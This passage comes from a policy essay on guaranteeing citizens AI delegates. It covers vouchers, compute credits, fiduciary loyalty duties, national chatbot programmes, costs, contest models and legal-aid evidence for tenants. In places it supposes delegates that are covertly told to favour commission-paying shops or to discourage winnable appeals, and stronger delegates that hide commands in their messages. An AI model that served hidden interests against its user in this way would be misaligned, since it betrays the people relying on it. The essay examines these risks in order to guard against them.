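He doesn't say how good the baseline would have to be. A public defender is a qualified lawyer, but one with too many clients may have only an hour for each. A public delegate wouldn't get tired, but a government could ration its compute, with much the same result. The delegate might then skim an insurer's 600 pages of medical records.

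Krier also points to Sweden's school vouchers, where the state pays and families choose the school. Under a similar "agent voucher" scheme, companies would run the delegates and compete for users, who could take their vouchers elsewhere if they were dissatisfied. He would make the vouchers generous for democratic decisions, healthcare and education, but would not spend public money on arguments about parking or lawn ornaments. A tenant might then have an excellent delegate for appealing against a benefits decision and none for negotiating her lease, even if the lease matters more to her.

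Someone would have to draw up the list of essential tasks, and Krier is wary of this because he wants central planners to make fewer decisions. So he also considers giving everyone compute credits to spend as they like. He thinks a mixture might work best, with a basic allowance for any purpose and extra support for democratic and legal matters.

Giving everyone equal credits is a poor way to cover rare, expensive problems. Suppose one person in twenty has a dispute each year that takes $150 of compute. A service that pays only for those disputes costs $7.50 per person. Giving everyone enough credits for such a dispute costs $150 per person, and smaller credits would not cover it. Credits work better for everyday tasks, such as comparing prices, because nearly everyone has such tasks and officials would struggle to judge who needs help with them.

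Krier mentions "right to an agent" provisions for cases where the market isn't enough, but doesn't spell out what they would contain. A legal right would probably matter most when public money was tight, because a government can quietly shrink a voucher, while someone with a right to a delegate could ask a court to enforce it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested sharing out compute. He had earlier backed an experiment that gave more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. According to TechSpot, he later wondered whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute", in which everyone gets a slice of the compute behind a future model, GPT-7. People could use their slice, resell it or donate it to cancer research, but he didn't say who would pay for it.

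A slice of a company's compute has an advantage over a fixed allowance because it grows when the total grows. But people who are behind on their rent would probably resell their slice. The scheme would then work like a basic income whose value depends on the price of that company's compute, and it would no longer ensure that anyone has a delegate.

### Should the state run the delegate?

Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that justice entitles every citizen to a delegate because one is useful for almost any aim in life. A right to sign up would not be enough, because the delegate would have to be good enough to make a real difference to ordinary people, even if others had stronger delegates or more of them. Sharp and colleagues leave open how good it would have to be, and whether the government should offer its own delegate or subsidise private ones.

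A government that runs a public delegate can keep advertising out of it and decide what it is trained to do. But when a claimant appeals against a stopped payment, the government running her delegate is also her opponent. Public defenders offer a partial answer, since the state pays them but they owe their loyalty to the defendant. A public delegate would need similar independence, for instance by being run by an agency that ministers can't instruct.

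Subsidies avoid this conflict but pay for whatever companies choose to sell. If the government contracts with a single provider, users may also find it hard to leave, and rivals may stop competing. Sharp and colleagues warn that this could reinforce inequality instead of reducing it.

A company could also voluntarily give everyone a delegate. In Meta's July 2025 statement, *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone an AI that knows them deeply and helps them achieve their goals. He contrasted this with a future in which AI does all the valuable work and people live on "a dole". Meta already reaches billions of people, so it could distribute delegates faster than most governments could. But the statement doesn't specify a price, a level of quality or any duty to users, and Meta could drop the plan.

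Krier would have a delegate follow the law first, then its provider's rules, and within those limits act as its user's tireless advocate. A provider could, for example, have its delegates refuse topics that might harm its brand. Krier relies on competition to keep providers honest, since users can leave.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who runs the delegate | Quality | Whom it obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
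| Krier's baseline service | Government or charities | Not settled | A baseline, not defined | The law, then the provider, then the user |
| Krier's vouchers and credits | Government | Competing companies | Whatever the voucher buys | The same |
| Universal basic agency | Government | A public body or subsidised companies | Enough to make a real difference | Not settled |
| Universal basic compute | Not stated | Whoever the recipient chooses | A share of a leading model's compute | Not stated |
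| Meta's personal superintelligence | Not stated | Meta | "Superintelligence" | The user, but with no stated duty |

### Opening up the leading models

A government could also let companies provide the delegates but stop them from controlling how the delegates behave. Greenblatt's main proposal, in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, is mandatory interoperability. AI companies would have to let outside firms retrain their models, with enough access to change how a model behaves and not just give it instructions. Inspectors would check that companies actually provided this access. A stricter version would require companies to hand their models to several secure third parties, which would offer the access themselves.

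A tenants' association could create a delegate for its members by taking the strongest model on the market, training it on thousands of leases and disputes, and making sure it never recommended a landlord's preferred insurer. Landlords could adapt the same model for themselves. The firms offering these delegates would compete over whose version was most loyal, and the AI company would earn money from each.

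Under Greenblatt's proposal, a company would keep its model and block misuse such as building a bioweapon, but its terms of service could not give it much other control. He prefers this to making companies publish their models, which he considers hard to achieve, and dangerous because anyone could then misuse a very capable model in that way. He compares his proposal with rules that separate telephone networks from the companies that sell calls, and with Chromium, the free software inside many competing web browsers.

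One reader of his post objected that models are already trained to be helpful, that most people have little personal data that would improve them, and that retraining does nothing about the stronger models AI companies keep for themselves. These are good objections if the models on sale already serve their users faithfully. They are weaker if a company defines helpfulness in a way that allows for its own interests, because an outside firm would then have something to fix. But the proposal doesn't help anyone who can't pay, and people would have to trust the outside firm instead of the AI company.

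### Delegates that don't belong to a platform

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) worry more about who controls the delegate than about who trains the model. Companies such as Amazon and Google make money by standing between buyers and sellers or between readers and publishers. If they also supply the delegates, they can favour their own products or sellers who pay them, and they will know each user as well as a close friend does. Kapoor and colleagues want people to have "agent advocates" instead. An advocate would represent its user as a lawyer represents a client, rather than acting like a matchmaker, who goes between two people and may have other interests.

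Their proposals would change several parts of the market:

- Governments would fund open models and affordable compute, so that an advocate didn't depend on the goodwill of a company that might later want its customers for itself.
- Competition authorities would stop platforms from blocking people's delegates, and might make them provide a connection for authorised ones.
- Users would have a right to take their data to another provider.
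- Delegates would carry credentials that identify who is responsible for them and could certify a duty to act for the user.
- Clearinghouses, modelled on the systems that process card payments, would check deals between delegates for fraud and collusion.

The credentials could help a user choose a delegate, since she can't check its loyalty herself. The right to take data elsewhere bears on a disagreement about switching costs. Krier expects them to approach zero, while Kapoor and colleagues expect them to rise, because a new delegate would have to learn what the old one picked up over years of work. Krier is right if the woman who moves house can take everything her delegate has learnt about her to a new provider. If she can only download a list of past chats, she will probably stay with a provider that serves her slightly badly.

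Kapoor and colleagues accept that their advocates may fail. Making a delegate loyal is still an unsolved technical problem, earlier attempts to weaken platforms' control often failed, and many people may prefer a convenient delegate from a company they already use. A firm that starts by serving its users could also become a platform later. *Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (2025) similarly argues that delegates that take over from platforms do their own ranking of what the user sees, so there is no reason to presume that they represent her. Shared technical standards let a delegate connect to a shop, but rules are still needed on whether the shop must let it in and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

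### What a duty of loyalty would require

Trustees, doctors, lawyers and investment advisers are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to act in the interests of the people who rely on them. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes treating conversational AI the same way, and notes that a fiduciary who breaks this duty may have to pay substantial penalties.

The duty is stricter than a ban on harm. Suppose a woman tells her delegate to buy a lamp for at most $30, and it buys one for $28. The delegate's provider has secretly told it to prefer a shop that pays a commission, and another shop sold the same lamp for $24. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, entitles the person they act for to all the benefits of their work. Although the woman got a lamp within her budget, the delegate was disloyal, and the law would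 count the extra $4 she paid as a harm.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, places the fiduciary duty on the company, not the AI system. He thinks it arises when a company controls things that matter to users, users can't protect themselves, and the company has invited them to rely on it. A product's design can be such an invitation, whatever the small print says. The company behind an ordinary assistant would therefore owe this duty to someone who has used the assistant for months and told it about her life. The company may still make a profit under this duty.

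The conflict of interest is itself the breach, whether or not anyone loses money. A trustee who invests a family's savings in her own business has broken her duty even if the business does well. A company must eliminate a conflict if it can. Otherwise, it must keep the conflict from affecting its decisions, and if that fails, it must stop the activity.

Lange gives four ways to neutralise a conflict of interest. A company should separate the staff who try to keep users engaged from those who decide how the AI treats them. Independent reviewers should check the AI's training against users' interests. The company should also record the reasons for its decisions and make particular people answerable for them. Lange doubts that these measures will always work because, unlike a financial adviser's commission, which is separate from her advice, training an AI to keep people using it builds the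 conflict into the AI.

The law could simply forbid shopping delegates from taking commissions. The conflict of interest is harder to eliminate when a free delegate is funded by advertising, because someone else would have to pay for it. A strict duty of loyalty could therefore leave poorer people with no delegate at all unless public money paid for one.

Lange also argues for duties of care, candour and good faith. A company would have to look for harms that users can't see themselves, warn users before it changes the AI in ways that matter, and let them keep their history, if possible in a form they can take elsewhere. He says his argument may not extend to open-weight models that people run themselves. He leaves conflicts between users for later work, but these would be common among delegates. If a landlord and a tenant both used the same company's delegate, the company would owe loyalty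 to both. A law firm would normally have to turn one of them away, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can't.

### What governments have done so far

Governments have mostly given people chatbots, not delegates that negotiate for them. Malta's programme is the broadest. In May 2026, OpenAI and the Maltese government announced a free year of ChatGPT Plus for any citizen who completed an AI course from the University of Malta (OpenAI, 2026). People can choose Microsoft's 365 Personal Copilot instead (Thian, *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access*).

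By early November, about 50,000 people had applied for the course and about 32,000 had finished it, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. About 574,000 people are eligible, according to Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* (2026), so fewer than 6% had qualified after about half a year. The course may teach people to use AI well, but it also puts off people who read with difficulty or work two jobs, and who might have gained the most.

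The cost of Malta's programme is secret. The Next Web (2026) calculated that a year of ChatGPT Plus for every resident would cost about $130 million at the list price, though Malta probably got a large discount. Subscriptions for the 32,000 people who had finished the course would cost under $8 million at that price. Silvio Schembri, the minister responsible, refused to publish the agreement with OpenAI because it contains commercially sensitive information, but offered to show it to an opposition member of parliament in confidence. Voters therefore can't judge whether the programme is good value or check what OpenAI promised in return.

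In May 2025, news outlets reported that everyone in the United Arab Emirates would get ChatGPT Plus for free, but this was never confirmed. *OpenAI and UAE in talks for free ChatGPT Plus for all* (Combs, 2025) said the two sides were in talks but had not reached a final deal. A day later, Emirates 24/7's *No Free ChatGPT Plus Subscriptions in the UAE* (2025) said the claims had no official basis. Khaleej Times (2025) traced them to a sentence in an OpenAI press release about enabling ChatGPT "nationwide", which didn't mention the paid version. A year later, OpenAI called Malta's programme a world first, which suggests that the Emirati one never happened.

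Estonia has given AI to schools rather than to all residents. The Ministry of Education and Research planned to train teachers by autumn 2025 and then give students access to leading AI applications (*Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*). Students had to wait until late January 2026 because Estonia first had to change the law to let schools use AI in lessons. The programme's first year covered about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers in all 154 upper secondary schools, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. Its €4 million budget, half of it from private partners, came to about €160 per person.

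By March, 7,700 students had activated their accounts, and just under half of them used the app each week. Fintech Baltic (2026) reported in May that about half of the 20,000 students were using it. Eurydice, the European Union's information network on education, reported in November that the programme was expanding to vocational schools. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI to test whether students learn more. Results were due later in 2026.

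The Estonian app deliberately doesn't do what its users ask. If a student asks for an essay about Greek gods, the app asks what the essay is for and helps her plan it. This makes sense for a school, which is supposed to teach her to write, but it would be a serious fault in a delegate. A government that pays for a delegate might be tempted to add similar aims, such as discouraging users from gambling or from appealing against official decisions.

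Other programmes mostly report how many people they reach. Malaysia is offering free AI subscriptions to 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026). OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries* reports that 44,000 educators in Kazakhstan sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month of a national programme. That is an average of about 34 prompts each, which shows that educators used the AI but doesn't show whether it helped anyone.

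Britain has come closer to a public delegate. In January 2026, Anthropic announced that the government had chosen it to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the official website, starting with support for people looking for work. An assistant like this could save people a lot of time with forms. But it belongs to the government, so a jobseeker whose benefits have been stopped might reasonably want a different assistant to write her appeal.

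Switzerland has paid for a model instead. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, along with its training data and methods. Nobody can withdraw it, and anyone can check how it was made, so people have unusually good evidence about whose interests it serves. But it is much weaker than the leading commercial models, and a Swiss tenant would still need a company to turn it into a delegate.

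### What it would cost

The table shows what it would cost to buy every adult a subscription at ChatGPT's list prices in a country with 10 million adults, or about 12.5 million people including children. For comparison, England and Wales spent about £1.9 billion on legal aid in 2022–23, or roughly £31 per resident. At that rate, the country in the table would spend about $500 million a year on legal aid.

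| What each adult gets | Price per month | Total per year | Multiple of legal aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot with advanced tools (ChatGPT Plus) | $20 | $2.4 billion | 5 |
| A delegate that works while its user is away (cheapest plan with Dots at launch) | $100 | $12 billion | 24 |
| The most advanced public models (ChatGPT Pro) | $200 | $24 billion | 48 |

The strongest of these would cost $1,920 per resident, roughly what many rich countries spend on education. Giving everyone as much AI as the heaviest users have would be unaffordable. If every adult used as much as the median OpenAI researcher, it would cost about $6 trillion a year, more than the output of any country this size.

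A government would pay less than these prices imply, because it could negotiate a discount, as Malta presumably did, and many people wouldn't sign up. If only 6% of adults took up the offer, the $100 plan would cost about $720 million a year, but the other 94% wouldn't have the delegate the program was meant to give them.

The government could also pay only for the months when people need a strong delegate. One month of the $100 plan per adult each year would cost $1 billion, or twice the legal aid budget. A tenant could use her month to renew her lease, and someone else could use theirs to fight an insurer. This works for disputes that come up once a year, but not for daily tasks such as watching for unclaimed benefits or comparing prices.

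Cheaper models would help too. If a government used an open-weight model that cost 30% as much to run, and subscription prices fell in proportion, the $12 billion plan would cost $3.6 billion. If AI prices kept falling as fast as they have been, today's $12 billion delegate would cost $1.2 billion in two years. But a government that wanted its citizens to keep up with landlords and insurers might have to keep spending $12 billion a year.

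## Would a guaranteed delegate make people's influence more equal?

A guaranteed minimum, meaning a delegate of a stated quality that everyone may use whatever their means, would help people most when nobody opposes them. Suppose a widow qualifies for a heating benefit of $90 a month but has never claimed it. A delegate that fills in the form gets her the full $90, even if her neighbour has a better delegate. This is an absolute benefit because it depends only on how good her own delegate is.

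A relative benefit depends on how the widow's delegate compares with other people's. If the town has money for only 1,000 heating grants and gives them to whoever applies first, a free delegate puts her ahead of people who apply by hand. Once everybody has a delegate, hers only keeps her from falling behind.

Under the contest formula, a guaranteed minimum can greatly increase a person's share and still leave most of the disputed money to the other side. Suppose a customer and her insurer disagree about a claim, and each gets a share of the money in proportion to the effort its delegates put in (*r* = 1). If she commits 1 unit and the insurer commits 100, she gets 1/101, or about 1%. A guaranteed delegate that raises her to 5 units gets her 5/105, or about 4.8%, which is almost five times as much, but the insurer still gets 95%. The guarantee can add more to her share in disputes where extra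 effort counts for less. If *r* is 0.5, the same delegate raises her share from 9% to 18%.

The insurer can also respond. Economists usually assume that each side in a contest keeps adding resources until another unit would win back less than one unit. If the disputed money is worth *V* and the customer commits *x*, the insurer does best by committing √(*Vx*) − *x*. Committing 100 units against her 1 is the insurer's best choice only if *V* is about 10,200 units. At that value, it would commit 221 units against her 5.

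| | Customer's effort | Insurer's effort | Customer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Guarantee, and the insurer does nothing | 5 | 100 | 4.8% |
| Guarantee, and the insurer makes its most profitable response | 5 | 221 | 2.2% |
| Guarantee, and the insurer also multiplies its effort by five | 5 | 500 | 1.0% |

The insurer's most profitable response takes back about two-thirds of what the customer gained. The two sides now use 226 units instead of 101 to divide the same money. In this model, the customer needs four times the effort to double her share. The insurer would start to cut back only if her delegate became stronger than its own.

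### A minimum, a cap or matching

When *r* is 1, only the ratio between the two sides matters, so cutting the insurer from 100 units to 20 helps the customer exactly as much as raising her from 1 to 5. A minimum of 5 and a cap of 20 together would give her 20%. Matching, where delegates meet only others of similar capability, would give her half.

A guaranteed minimum costs public money, and the other side can still outspend it. A cap prevents this but can also hold back useful work, as Sharp and colleagues warn. A large company might use the same AI system to argue about claims and to search for new drugs, so a limit on the system's capability would affect both.

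A narrower cap would limit the effort each side may put into one kind of dispute, much as courts limit the length of written arguments. For example, an insurance ombudsman could allow each side an hour of a delegate's time per claim. The insurer could get around this by preparing for months, then sending a delegate that stays within the hour. It could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where an inspector would struggle to see how long it had worked.

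Kapoor and colleagues think matching might slow an arms race. Chan and colleagues (2025) add a security reason in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. A strong delegate may be better at hiding commands in its messages, so a person might want hers to deal only with delegates no stronger than itself. If everyone followed that rule, only equally strong delegates could deal with each other. People with the guaranteed delegate would also lose access to most banks, employers and landlords, unless the law required those organisations to use a delegate of the same grade.

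Someone would have to grade the delegates. An owner can modify a delegate after its test, and Chan and colleagues think catching this would probably require analysing records of what the delegate has done. Doing that without exposing its user's private affairs is an open problem. Graders can also be careless. TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often carried out no checks, and one study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than sites without its certificate.

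General ability is also a poor guide to bargaining strength. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament in a simulated market like those that match shippers with hauliers. Nine language models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), faced programs built for negotiating. The language models lost significantly to the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. The best models of late 2026 might do better, but an insurer required to match its customer's model size could use one of these programs instead.

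Speed also matters. In Liang and Xu's games, flagship models took 3.25 rounds on average to reach a deal and the weakest tier took 2.75, so the weaker models lost less to delay. Matching delegates fairly would require testing how well each one bargains in each kind of deal.

### What free lawyers have done for tenants

Free legal representation is the closest thing to a guaranteed delegate that researchers have tested at any scale. In Memphis, 91% of landlords but only 5% of tenants have a lawyer in eviction cases. *Legal Assistance for Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin, 2024) compared 307 randomly chosen tenants facing eviction who were offered a free lawyer with 833 who were not. Having a lawyer cut the chance of an eviction judgment within 180 days by 22.5 percentage points, from 61%. It also halved the amount courts ordered tenants to pay, a reduction of about $1,200.

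Most of this effect depended on money from a separate emergency fund that paid overdue rent. In the first part of the trial, lawyers could help tenants apply to the fund. The average payment was about $4,000, according to Proof Over Precedent's *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (2026), an interview with Caspi and Rafkin. After the fund closed in January 2023, lawyers still delayed judgments, but the reduction at 180 days shrank to 8 points, which could easily be due to chance. Other studies found that the fund alone also did little, so tenants seem to have needed both the money and help getting it.

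Caspi and Rafkin conclude that lawyers helped mainly by changing tenants' fallback if negotiations failed, and had little effect on how well tenants bargained. Tenants with lawyers did not report noticeably different dealings with their landlords outside court, though only 39% of the people contacted answered that survey. Still, after the fund had closed, 42% of tenants preferred a lawyer to $1,000 in cash, even though their average income was about $1,400 a month and a lawyer cost at most $350. Most said that a lawyer would reduce their stress. A delegate might offer some of the same relief even when it doesn't change the result.

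The effects in New York City look larger. In an early randomised trial in the city's housing court, 22% of tenants with a lawyer had a judgment against them, compared with 51% of tenants without one. In 2017 the city began to guarantee free legal help, one group of postcodes at a time. According to *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024), Cassidy and Currie studied court records from this programme and found that lawyers reduced eviction orders by 32 percentage points and lengthened cases by almost three months. Their study was not randomised, so some of the difference may come from which tenants got help.

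Other trials found little or no benefit, including a large one in California that found no effect on eviction orders. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) reports a Massachusetts trial that randomly offered some tenants a lawyer of their own and referred the rest to a lawyer who helped people on the day of their hearing. It found no significant evidence that tenants offered their own lawyer did better. This fits the idea that a basic delegate can be good enough, but the trial covered fewer than 200 cases and could have missed a modest gain.

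In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak studied people appealing decisions about their unemployment benefits. Random offers of free help from a respected law-school clinic made no detectable difference to whether they won, and delayed their cases by about two weeks.

Very limited help may make almost no difference in a contest. LegalAidResearch summarises a study in which helping Californian tenants only with writing their first reply to the court had no measurable effect on how their cases ended. Public defenders with too many clients may also have little time for each. Caspi has studied how they divide that time, but none of the trials above measured how overload affects clients. A government that guaranteed everyone a delegate would therefore need to state how much work the delegate may do on each case, as well as which model it runs on.

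### How landlords responded

The quality of the landlord's lawyer matters too. Pish (2026), in *Professional Landlord Attorneys Result in Higher Costs for Tenants and More Evictions*, summarises a study of eviction cases in Massachusetts between 2019 and 2022. Lawyers who specialised in evictions finished cases faster, won more money from tenants and secured more completed evictions than other lawyers representing landlords. They also worked more often for corporate landlords, who may bring stronger cases, so skill may not explain the whole difference.

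Landlords can also recover their losses outside court. Collinson and colleagues compared homes on either side of boundaries between New York postcodes where tenants got free lawyers at different times. Within two years, advertised rents rose by $22 to $38 a month where free lawyers had been introduced. They estimate that the average tenant household was nearly $12 a month worse off, even after counting the value of protection against eviction. The estimate depends on their model, but the benefits in court would have to be more than twice as large to reverse it.

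Abramson (2024), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Policies*, reaches a similar result with a model of the rental market. In the model, stronger protection against eviction raises rents and leaves tenants worse off, while help with paying the rent leaves them better off. Insurers might likewise respond to guaranteed delegates by raising prices. If delegates won each customer an extra $50 a year, an insurer could add much of that to everyone's premium.

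Unlike lawyers, AI delegates can be copied cheaply, which helps both tenants and landlords. The charity in Memphis needed a lottery because it couldn't find lawyers for thousands of tenants a month, whereas a government could give each of them a copy of a delegate and pay only for the computing. But delegates could also make evictions cheaper. Today a landlord has to pay court fees and usually a lawyer to evict someone, which gives him a reason to wait when a tenant is two weeks late. If a delegate prepared the case for almost nothing, he might file at once. Tenants would then have better help in each case but might face more cases.

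### Would a public delegate come in time and stay loyal?

The replies to Greenblatt's post raise harder problems than cost. One reader thinks good enough delegates would come too late, after people with skill and money had already entrenched themselves. Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, replied that governments rarely adopt untested ways of coordinating people, so anyone who wants new methods to be ready should test them in practice now. This is a good argument for starting with modest public delegates while most people still have wages and votes.

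The same reader thinks the powerful would capture any system that gives everyone a delegate. Someone would have to train the delegates to be loyal to their users and pay to run them for people who no longer earn anything. Everyone in power would want to weaken the system because it would threaten them. A government could insist that delegates obey its laws first, which sounds reasonable, and then rewrite the laws. Krier's proposal also puts the law first, so it would have the same weakness.

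Dropping the law from the list would be dangerous too. Another reader predicts that delegates loyal only to their own users would cause conflicts that could end in war, and notes that some of those users would be sociopaths. The guarantee therefore needs limits, and whoever writes them has power over every delegate. The limits would be harder to abuse if they were short and public, and if a court could strike down changes to them.

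A reader who thinks the powerful are divided expects many parties to compete, some to corrupt such a system and others to protect it. Even a president has to win support from factions that want different things. Such competition helped people on a small scale when Perplexity fought Amazon in court and shoppers kept their assistant. It offers less protection when the powerful agree. Landlords, insurers and benefits offices have little to compete over, and might all prefer a public delegate that isn't very good at appeals.

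A single provider would make capture easier, because one change would reach everyone. Kapoor and colleagues note that access to the most capable models depends on Silicon Valley executives and, for Chinese models, ultimately on the leadership of the Communist Party. If a country guaranteed all its citizens a delegate from one company, that company or its home government could weaken every citizen's position at once.

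The change could also be hard to notice if it came as a secret instruction, like the one to prefer a shop that pays a commission. Suppose a ministry tells the public delegate not to encourage hopeless appeals, and the delegate then talks 5,000 people a year out of appeals they would have won. If each appeal was worth $2,000, those people would lose $10 million a year without knowing it.

Inspectors could look for this by giving the delegate pairs of equally strong invented cases, one against a private landlord and one against the benefits office. If the delegate recommended appealing in 80% of the landlord cases and 50% of the benefits cases, the ministry would have to explain why. Users could also get a second opinion from another provider's delegate, but only if the guarantee covered more than one provider.

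### What people need besides a delegate

Some people have nothing to bargain with, and a loyal delegate cannot solve that problem on its own. Greenblatt wants delegates to help people use the power they still have, but such a delegate can do little for a labourer if robots have replaced him and he owns nothing.

Suppose two people have 1 and 100 units of money, and the poorer person's delegate gets half as much out of each unit. If influence is proportional to what the delegates get out of the money, her share of the total influence is 0.5%. Giving her an equally good delegate raises it to 1%. Moving 10 units from the richer person to her raises it to 5.8% if she keeps the worse delegate, and to 10.9% if she also gets the better one.

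Giving people shares in companies would move resources in this way, and the shares would keep paying if wages fell. As with slices of compute, people in need would be tempted to sell them, so a public fund could hold shares that people couldn't sell and pay everyone an income from them. Delegates would make the fund more valuable to its members, because each member's delegate could read the companies' proposals and vote as the member would want, instead of leaving the vote to the fund's managers.

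Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that new institutions alone would not be stable, because AI weakens powerful people's reasons to maintain them. They want technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful. Greenblatt doubts that this would keep people useful for much longer, since companies already have huge incentives to make workers more productive with AI, and the same progress speeds up those workers' replacement. If he is right, people will need to own something before their work loses its value.

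Votes are the one resource that people already hold equally, and a guaranteed minimum would survive only as long as voters could defend it. Elections therefore have to be safe from people who use many delegates to pose as many voters. One reply to Greenblatt suggests voting in person, at least until robots can pass for people. This would protect the count but exclude some housebound people unless an official visited them.

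Delegates would also need courts that can hear the cases of the people they represent. According to a survey that Collinson and colleagues cite, low-income Americans get too little legal help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems. If delegates took even a fraction of these problems to court, waits could grow by years unless governments paid for more judges. Waiting can help a tenant who stays in her home in the meantime, but it hurts a tenant who needs her deposit back to rent another home.

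The law also has to give people something to argue. Caspi says that in Memphis a tenant who is behind on the rent has only a few possible defences. A better delegate would have had the same few to choose from.
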